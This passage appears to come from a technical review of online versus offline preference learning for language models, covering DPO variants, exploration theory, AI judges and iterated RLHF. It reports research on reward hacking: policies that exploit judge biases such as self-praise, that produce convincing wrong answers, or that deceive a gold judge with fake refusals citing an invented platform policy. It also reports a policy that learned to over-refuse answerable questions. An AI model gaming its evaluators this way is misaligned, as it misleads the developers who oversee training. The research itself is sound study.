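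If this explanation is right, a small reward model should be enough to judge a larger policy's responses. The researchers tested this by drawing up to 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and having reward models of different sizes pick the best. A much smaller reward model did almost as well as one the size of the policy. But picking the best of 25 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence from the original policy of at most about 2.3. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more reliable when policies moved much further, so the best-of-25 result doesn't show that a small reward model is safe for a long training run.

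Online training should also lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Two experiments used such tasks. In one, the model summarized each post in two words, so there was little to plan. Online DPO reached a win rate of 23.2%, compared with 21.9% for the offline policy it started from. In the other, both the labels and the final scores came from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden human-written summary. To learn this measure perfectly, a reward model would have to memorize the hidden summaries, which would also make it easy to write the ideal answer. Online DPO changed the average score from 0.354 to 0.352. A second offline pass raised it to 0.358, so the offline policy hadn't reached its limit.

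Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model isn't given the text that determines the labels, so its scores for new summaries may be inaccurate. A stronger test would change only how hard the responses are to write, keeping their length and the reward model's accuracy fixed.

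Another experiment suggests that the source of the labelled responses matters too. The team replaced the original dataset's summaries, which came from many models, with samples from the fine-tuned model itself, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then reached a win rate of 56.8%, and online DPO on new samples from the same model reached 58.8%. The gap was only 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 on the original dataset. Sampling from the offline policy and training again still raised the win rate to 65.2%, although the extra training may explain part of that gain.

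### Models that cannot represent the right answer

Swamy and colleagues' proof of equivalence assumes that reward models and policies can represent the same things. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes cases where they can't. The table gives its results, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimization.

| What the models can represent | Outcome |
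|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy |
| The true reward but not the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither, with reward models that match the policies' implicit rewards | RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both |
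| Neither, when one set of models is more expressive than the other | Either method can win |

In this analysis, online DPO gets new labels from the true preferences, so the fourth row gives a reason to buy fresh labels. If a reward model can't be accurate on all answers, it needs to be accurate on the ones the policy writes. In the earlier example about length, readers stop reading at 250 words. Suppose the reward model can only learn that length is good or that length is bad. Labels on 50-word answers teach it that length is good. If the policy now writes 500-word answers, labels on those teach it that length is bad. Neither rule is correct for all lengths, but the second is correct for the answers the policy now writes.

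Shi and colleagues also show that RLHF can need fewer labels than DPO even when both methods could represent the right answer. They consider two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this and needs roughly $k\log d$ labels to reach a given accuracy. DPO needs roughly $d$, because its probability for the first token also depends on which second tokens are likely to follow, and this can involve all the features. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, RLHF needs about 92 labels and DPO about 10,000. The comparison ignores constant factors and applies to an artificial task, but it makes precise the argument that learning to judge responses takes fewer labels than learning to write them.

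Shi and colleagues tested the theory with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a gold reward model. When they froze half of the policy's layers so that it couldn't learn the best behaviour, reinforcement learning with the true reward beat online DPO. When they weakened the reward model instead, online DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, ordinary reward models ranked held-out responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward as the number of labels fell. They list the small size of their models as a limitation.

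### Pessimism and optimism

With a frozen reward model, the policy can sample unfamiliar responses, but this provides no new evidence of whether people like them. Fresh labels provide that evidence, and the developer must then choose which responses to label. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases this choice on how uncertain the reward model is.

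They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a pair of responses whose features differ by $v$, the uncertainty is

$$\Gamma(v)=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i v_i v_i^{\top}$$

where the sum covers the pairs already labelled, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Suppose 400 labelled pairs differed by one unit of length and four differed by one unit of formality. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the uncertainty about one more unit is $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$ for length and $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$ for formality. A new comparison between a formal and an informal answer would therefore be more informative than another between a long and a short one.

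The same uncertainty should affect offline and online training in opposite ways. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and response C has an estimate of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. Offline, nobody will check C, so a careful developer subtracts the uncertainty and prefers A, by 0.55 to 0.2, which is called pessimism. Online, labellers can check C in the next round, so the developer adds the uncertainty and tries C, by 1.2 to 0.65, which is called optimism. If C turns out to be bad, the developer has used a few labels and the policy then avoids it. If C is excellent, the developer has found a response that a pessimistic developer would have missed.

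For offline training, Xiong and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy whose features the data cover. One version is also very likely to be at least as good as a chosen reference policy, however poor the data. For iterative training, they use a main policy that maximizes the current reward estimate under a KL penalty, and a second policy that generates responses that differ from the main policy's where the reward model is most uncertain, within a limit on how far the two policies may diverge. Labellers compare one response from each. The second policy's responses may be poor, but the developer uses them only to collect information. If a good offline dataset is available, the reference model can replace the second policy.

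Each label reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so this kind of exploration can eventually stop. With 10 features and $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty can exceed 0.5 for at most 228 comparisons, however many rounds there are. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

Their practical algorithm uses variants of the main policy for exploration. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2. This result shows that the whole procedure works well, but not how much the exploration contributed.

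### One term with opposite signs

The formula for uncertainty relies on fixed features, but the features inside a neural network change as it trains, and reliable uncertainty estimates for such networks are very hard to construct. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the problem with a method called VPO. They calculate how good the best policy would be if a given reward model were correct. Call this value $J^*(r)$. Many reward models fit a limited set of labels about equally well. VPO picks one with a high $J^*$ for online training and one with a low $J^*$ for offline training. It does this by minimizing

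$$\ell(r,D)-s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual reward-model loss summed over the labelled pairs, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term, and $s$ is $+1$ online and $-1$ offline.

Labels reveal only differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score would raise $J^*$ without changing the fit. To rule this out, Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero on responses from a fixed calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. In the derivation of DPO, the reward is $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and $J^*(r)$ is the average of the second term. On the calibration policy's responses the reward averages zero, which gives $J^*$ in terms of the policy's probabilities. Leaving out a constant, the loss becomes

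$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+s\,\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\ell_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss summed over the pairs. Offline, the new term rewards the policy for keeping the calibration responses likely. If these are the preferred responses in the dataset, the method is DPO with imitation, the remedy that Liu and colleagues tested. Online, the sign changes and the term pushes the policy away from the calibration responses.

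The three-response example from the discussion of DPO shows the effect. The reference model produces responses A, B and C with probability one third each, and the only label marks A as better than B. The table uses the reference model for calibration, with $\alpha\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | DPO loss | Offline VPO loss | Online VPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| A-heavy | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
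| C-heavy | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The offline version favours the A-heavy policy because nobody has judged C. The online version strongly favours the C-heavy policy, but favouring it helps only if labellers then judge C. Each new label also makes the exploration term less important relative to the rest of the loss.

How often the pairs compare C with A or B depends on how the developer samples the responses. VPO samples both from the current policy. The C-heavy policy gives C 99% of the time, so only about 2% of its pairs would compare C with A or B. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO; Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds a similar term to DPO but takes one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model. About two thirds of the pairs would then compare C with A or B.

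Cen and colleagues ran simulations with 10 possible responses and averaged the results over 50 runs. They found that optimism did slightly worse than plain estimation for the first 100 rounds but better in the long run. The pessimistic version did consistently better offline. It also performed well with three language models on a multiple-choice science test and avoided the overoptimization seen in other methods.

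### How many rounds exploration needs

Theorists often judge online methods by their regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$ and $J$ is the KL-penalized objective with the true reward. A related measure, sample complexity, is the number of labels needed to bring the shortfall below a chosen level with high probability. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a regret bound can be converted into a sample complexity bound under suitable conditions.

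For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt{dT}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks with $1/\sqrt{T}$. In Liu and colleagues' offline guarantee, the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ labels if the dataset covers the best policy well enough.

The online bound's rate is encouraging, but the bound includes a factor of $e^{2B+B/\beta}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward model's parameters. With $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 163,000. Even with a single feature, the bound on the average shortfall would not fall below one point until about 26 billion rounds. Real training may do far better than the bound, but developers can't use the bound to decide how many labels to buy. Xie and colleagues' guarantee for XPO avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ and covers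 more general models.

They also prove that ordinary online DPO can fail even with a fresh label in every round. They construct a case with only two possible responses, in which the reference model rarely gives the better one. The policy can't get a label for a response it never samples. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a fixed chance that every policy stays at least one eighth of a point short of the best for

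$$T=\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. This is only 6 rounds with $\beta=0.05$ but 134,000 with $\beta=0.01$. The result doesn't apply at all to $\beta=0.1$. Deliberate exploration therefore matters most when the penalty is weak and the best policy lies far from the reference model. With a stronger penalty, the best policy stays closer to what the reference model already writes, and ordinary sampling is more likely to find it.

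In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as versions of online DPO without XPO's exploration term, while using significantly less preference data. A developer can also explore by choosing which of many sampled pairs to send to labellers, without changing how the policy trains.

### The theories against the experiments

Coverage and an advantage in learning to judge explain different parts of the gap between online and offline training, because experiments define the two kinds of training differently. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the online arm trained on one batch of samples from an existing policy, labelled by a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta called almost the same procedure offline and compared it with training on samples that they kept refreshing. The same judge scored the responses in both arms, so an advantage in learning to judge can't explain why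 refreshing helped. Coverage is a more plausible explanation, since samples from the starting model become less representative of the policy's responses as training changes it.

Coverage also fits He and colleagues' finding that DPO eventually declined as drift increased, while GRPO kept improving. Their dialogue results, in which offline DPO slightly outperformed online DPO, are harder to explain. The coverage bound is never worse for RLHF than for DPO, but a bound only limits how badly a method can do, so the method with the better bound can still perform worse in practice.

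Noisy or inconsistent labels may be part of the reason. Most of these proofs assume that one true reward produces everyone's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Swamy and colleagues themselves say this assumption is unreasonable when labels come from many people. DPO relies on the same formula, so neither method can represent such preferences exactly, and Shi and colleagues' analysis then often gives no consistent winner. These studies did not measure how far the labels departed from the formula, so this explanation is a guess.

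The prediction that the gap between online and offline training should grow on longer tasks, which take more planning, also hasn't been tested well. The web agents discussed earlier gained more from online training than from DPO, but they differed in size and data. In Meta's runs, the gap was much smaller in mathematics than in chat, although mathematical answers are particularly easy to check. The mathematics and chat tests use different scales, so this result doesn't clearly contradict the prediction.

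The hardest result for these theories to explain is DeepMind's finding that training on the pairs from an online run usually worked much worse when the pairs were shuffled. Shuffling changes neither the coverage of the data nor the simplicity of the reward. The proofs compare the policies that perfect optimization would eventually reach, but a real run takes a limited number of small steps. To explain the result, a theory would have to describe how the policy changes during training as well as the final policy.

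## Replacing the human labeller with an AI judge, 2024 to 2026

Exploration helps only if the new responses get labelled, and people can't do this at every step of a training run. Since 2024, several groups have replaced them with an AI judge, a language model that compares responses. Fresh labels become cheap because the judge needs no contract or training period and responds almost at once. But the policy then learns the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

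### One step of online AI feedback

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The policy trains on that pair straight away, using DPO, IPO or SLiC. The method needs no reward model.

Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO, but the response pairs come from the current policy (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). Each update treats the sampled responses as fixed. A judge may favour the response shown first, so Guo and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

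The policy changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 comparisons. Human labels at $1.50 each would have cost $384,000, and an AI judge at one or two cents per comparison would have cost about $2,600 to $5,100.

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The offline policies trained on existing human labels. Human raters then compared the best online and offline versions:

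| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Quality out of 5, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |

The online versions of IPO and SLiC also beat their offline versions on summaries, winning 65% and 71% of comparisons. Online training made responses significantly longer, but raters still preferred its summaries to those of similar length from other methods.

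The experiment also provides evidence on overoptimization. On the summarization task, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at around step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it after step 4,000 and kept improving during a run of about 12,000 steps. Gemini Pro, which had not supplied the training labels, judged these comparisons.

### How much the judge contributes

The online arm had fresher labels than the offline arm, but it also learned from a much stronger model. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller judges. In comparisons scored by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the training judge, but only 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which was the same size as the policy. Human raters gave the policy trained with the smallest judge 3.41 out of 5, about the same as offline DPO's 3.46. Most of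 the advantage in the table therefore depended on a strong judge.

Another comparison kept the sampling online but replaced the judge with a frozen reward model trained on AI feedback. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one trained on direct feedback from PaLM 2-L. The paper's explanation is that the reward model became less reliable as the policy changed, but it may also have been a worse judge from the start.

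The result with PaLM 2-XS is also relevant to self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced at about the same time. In that method, the policy judges its own responses, so the developer doesn't need a second model. This can work because judging a response is often easier than writing one. But the judge can be no larger than the policy, so the developer gives up the benefit of a stronger judge.

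*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that binary choices limit the use of AI judges and trains the policy on the judge's numerical rewards instead.

### Open recipes and the number of samples

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe for groups without labellers or access to a company's internal tools. They call online human feedback "usually infeasible for open-source communities with limited resources", so they replaced it with a preference model, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on a mixture of public datasets. The model takes a prompt and two responses, A and B, and predicts the letter of the better one. Its estimated probability that A is better is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities it gives the two letters.

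Training then proceeds in rounds. The current policies write responses to new prompts, the preference model labels them, and the policy trains with DPO on all the pairs collected so far. Dong and colleagues report strong results on chat benchmarks and have released their code, data and models.

The preference model was trained only on old labels, so the recipe amounts to training on fresh samples with a frozen reward model. A general-purpose judge such as PaLM 2-L may add knowledge that the preference dataset lacks. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the preference model picked the better response in 98.3% of ordinary chat pairs but only 65.8% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Hard pairs probably become more common as the policy improves.

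Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, measured how many online samples a developer needs. They trained Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, with offline DPO on 10,000 or 100,000 pairs. Starting from the version trained on 10,000, they also collected new pairs. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses and a small preference model, Pair-RM, picked the best and worst. The scores are a win rate on a chat benchmark and an average over tests of knowledge and reasoning:

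| Training | Chat | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 8.8 | 54.7 |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs | 12.7 | 55.3 |
| Offline DPO, 100,000 pairs | 14.9 | 56.0 |
| Offline 10,000, then 1,000 online | 12.7 | 55.3 |
| Offline 10,000, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.3 |
| Offline 10,000, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.3 |

On the chat benchmark, training on 10,000 offline pairs and then 10,000 online pairs did about as well as training on 100,000 offline pairs, with a fifth as many pairs in total. Online training didn't help on the other tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy is unlikely to gain new knowledge from its own responses.

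The saving is uncertain because the benchmark has only 500 questions. At a win rate near 15%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, almost as large as the gain from the online pairs. The prompts also differed. More than a quarter of the offline pairs concerned Reddit summaries, whereas all the online prompts came from UltraFeedback, which is closer to ordinary chat. The policy generated all its online responses in one round, so the experiment doesn't test whether repeated refreshing would save more.

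### The judge as a proxy

Fresh AI labels can correct a reward model where it disagrees with the judge, but they can't correct the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for a response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. A policy can raise its average score by writing better responses or by writing responses with a larger $B$. In reward hacking, average bias rises while true quality stays flat or falls. A new label on every response doesn't prevent this, because each label contains the same bias.

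Nobody observes $B$ directly, so the team added known biases to a judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following and medical questions, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. In each run, a response earned a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise of itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, where the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it levelled off or fell.

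Self-praise did the most harm. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. On an instruction-following test, the model trained with the bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the one trained without it. But the model trained with the bonus scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, so a developer who relied on that benchmark could have missed the problem.

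Some biases were easier for the policy to find than others. In the instruction-following runs, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words tended to appear in good responses, so training for quality also made them more common, whereas self-praise was more common in bad responses.

A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in a judge only if it sometimes writes responses that trigger the flaw. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge that accepted every mathematical answer lacking the usual box around the result. One policy began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy wrote only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. Limited exploration, which makes good responses harder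 to find, can therefore also protect the developer. A method that explores more widely may find more good responses but also more of the judge's weaknesses.

### Fluent wrong answers

Biases that nobody planted also cause trouble. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics, with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Every problem had a known answer, so Wang could measure true accuracy without another judge. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy before and after 150 training steps.

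| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Known correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose with every judge in the table, but accuracy didn't. The control run with known answers improved, so the policy could learn from this procedure when the reward was correct. A smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, made no clear gain even in the control. One accepted solution correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The largest judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

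A self-rewarding policy can also learn to give wrong answers that it judges correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen models on their own judgements with reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate on mathematics problems rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou also proves that the pass rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. If a policy is right 95% of the time, its judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 points, so the possible overstatement is largest on tasks that the policy does badly.

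### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score may be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on scores from a gold model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against those judges.

Judges that scored without reasoning all led to severe overoptimization. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Giving the largest judge written criteria for each prompt raised its agreement with the gold model from 87.8 to 89.7 (100 is perfect), but the policies still overoptimized.

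Policies trained against the judges that reasoned kept earning higher scores from the gold model, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the researchers read the responses of the best policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to deceive the gold model. When asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, it refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added an assessment that praised the refusal, and invented a platform policy to match. More than 100 examples followed this pattern.

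The team rewrote the gold model's instructions to target the trick, but the model still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5. The training run met the usual standard for success in gold-model simulations, and only human readers noticed that it had failed.

Reasoning judges also reduce the saving that makes AI feedback attractive. The team used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Judging responses in pairs instead of one at a time made training roughly six times slower.

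### A judge that rejects good answers

A judge can also do harm by being too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. At its ordinary setting, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain. They therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the answers the policy gave before this training.

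Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. After training, the policy refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it could answer before. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

To confirm the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed set of verdicts that accepted as many answers as a real answer key, then changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The policy refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The overall abstention rate hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed the loss.

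Wrongly accepted answers generalized much less to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points, because the policy had mostly memorized individual mistakes. A judge's error does more damage if the policy can recognize where it applies from the kind of question or the form of the answer.

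### Stronger judges, revised criteria and audits

A stronger judge often helps. In Wang's mathematics experiments, larger judges from the same family were fooled less. When Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the policy refused none of the questions about former capitals that it could previously answer. But an 8-billion-parameter policy deceived GPT-4.1, which shows that a policy can still exploit weaknesses in a much stronger model.

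Adding judges helps less than expected because judges tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former capitals. In Zhou's experiments, a panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of the policy's convincing errors, even though all the judges had to agree.

Developers can also revise the judge's instructions without collecting new labels. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. Revising the instructions can fix a fault that someone has noticed and can describe, but it may create another.

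The main reason to keep people involved is that somebody first has to notice the fault. Yue and Vance recommend that the developer audit the judge before training by running it on answers known to be right and counting its rejections by type of question. They also recommend counting the policy's refusals by type of question after training. Their own audit used an AI model with access to the correct answers, and human annotators agreed with the model on 93% of the items they could settle.

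However, a small audit can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions the developers had tuned on 15 software directories. The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. An audit should use examples that were not used to tune the judge, and later audits should include the current policy's responses.

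### Written feedback from an expert

People can teach the AI judge as well as audit it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) develops a form of iterated RLHF for tasks that only a few experts can assess. A small AI judge scores the policy's responses during training. Periodically, an expert writes critiques of the latest responses, and the developer uses them to update the judge.

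In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote experiment plans for AI alignment research. In both tasks, the judge began as a copy of the policy. Larger Claude models served as the expert, scoring each response out of 100 and writing a detailed critique of it.

The researchers tried two main ways to turn critiques into a training signal. One was to change the judge's instructions. A strong model read ten graded responses, compared the expert's critiques with the judge's, and wrote new marking criteria. The researchers generated several versions and kept the ones that made the judge's scores agree best with the expert's. After every 50 training steps, they checked 100 new responses with the expert and revised the criteria if quality had fallen.

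The other approach was to fine-tune the judge on the critiques themselves, teaching it to write the expert's critique of a story and then the expert's score. During reinforcement learning, the judge wrote its own critique of each new story and then a score, which served as the reward.

To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then calculated how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

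| Method | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judge never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Revised criteria | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches of critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger batches of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Revising the criteria helped with stories, mostly on the first revision, but for plans it did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better on both tasks.

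When the team trained a story judge on the same number of responses using only the expert's scores, without the written critiques, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. Critiques probably help the judge more with stories it hasn't seen because they identify particular strengths and weaknesses.

The researchers also retrained the story policy from its starting point with the judge from each round. Training with the second-round or third-round judge recovered the full gain. Training with the first-round judge, which had been trained only on critiques of the starting policy's stories, did not. This suggests that fresh critiques helped, although the later judges had also been trained on more critiques.

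The method still needs a lot of expert time. The smallest fine-tuning set-up for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each later round, so three updates would bring the total to 7,500. If a human expert spent 15 minutes on each, this would take nearly 1,900 hours. Very small batches are risky because fine-tuning on too few critiques at first made the judge agree less with the expert.

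Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds per method and used no human experts. Their results show that a small model can learn to imitate a larger model's judgement efficiently, but human experts may disagree more with one another and write less thorough critiques. Like other gold-model simulations, the experiment couldn't detect a policy that had learned to fool the expert.

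## How retraining loops fail

A round of fresh labels corrects the reward model on the responses labellers saw. In iterated RLHF those responses come from the policy, so the policy determines which of the reward model's errors the labels can reveal. A fault can survive many rounds if it never appears in the policy's responses, if it appears in all of them, or if labellers like it.

### A game between the policy and its reward model

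Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the retraining loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower reacts. The policy leads by producing responses, and the reward model follows when the developer fits it to labels on those responses. A good leader plans for the follower's reaction, but ordinary algorithms such as PPO optimize the policy as if the current reward model would never change.

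Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the KL-penalized objective for a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a reward model with parameters $\phi$. Let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the reward model's loss on labelled responses from that policy, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters that minimize this loss. The leader's problem is to maximize $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. Here $\theta$ appears twice, because a change in the policy alters both its score under the current reward model and the next reward model. The gradient therefore has two terms:

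$$\nabla_\theta F^{\top}=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J^{\top}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}-\underbrace{(\nabla_\phi J)^{\top}\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L}_{\text{parameter-steering gradient}}$$

The steering term is easiest to read from right to left. The factor $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$ measures how the gradient of the reward model's loss changes when the policy's responses change. The inverse of $\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L$, the curvature of the loss, converts that change in gradient into a change in the reward model's parameters. The factor $\nabla_\phi J$ gives the effect of this parameter change on the policy's score.

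PPO follows only the first term. The paper calls the resulting failure alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the exploiting responses fails to stop it. The main text attributes this to retraining that reinforces the errors. The appendix gives an informal account that is more plausible when the labels are accurate. Labeling overrated responses does lower their scores, but by then the policy has moved on to responses that have not been labeled. In the earlier length example, the developer corrects the preference for 600-word answers, and the policy starts filling its answers with headings instead.

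### A loop that settles in the wrong place

The paper also proves that a simple loop can get stuck even if every label is correct. In the proof, each response is a point in space, and true quality is highest at one target point. The reward model is linear, so its score rises steadily in one direction. The policy always gives the single response with the best score after a penalty for distance from the origin, and this response lies in that same direction from the origin. A label on it can change the reward model only along that direction, so the policy and the reward model stay on the line where they started.

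Suppose a response's quality is $10e^{-0.3s}$, where $s$ is its squared distance from the target (2, 2). The loop starts along the horizontal axis, where the best response is (2, 0), with a quality of 3.0. With a penalty strength of 0.2 and small updates, the paper's equations imply that the loop settles near (3.2, 0), where quality is 2.0. The reward model's score there is also 2.0. Since the loop now gives the reward model only that response, and its score is already correct, further labels on it would change nothing.

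This example is extreme because the policy never varies its response. A language model samples many different responses, some of which would lie off the line. But reinforcement learning tends to reduce this variety, so the problem could grow as training continues.

In a less restrictive simulation, Gauthier and colleagues used a small neural network as the reward model. The policy first moved towards the best response, then drifted away from it. Enlarging the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated this drift. Keeping every past label also let the policy approach the best response, whereas keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help. This agrees with the earlier simulation by Wolf and colleagues, in which pooling labels worked best. A developer who uses a large reward model and keeps every past label may therefore see much less of this failure.

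### Foresighted policy optimization

To restore the missing term, the paper proposes foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an approximate version of it to each response's score. If the developer trains the reward model to match true quality $U$ by minimizing squared error, the correction is

$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

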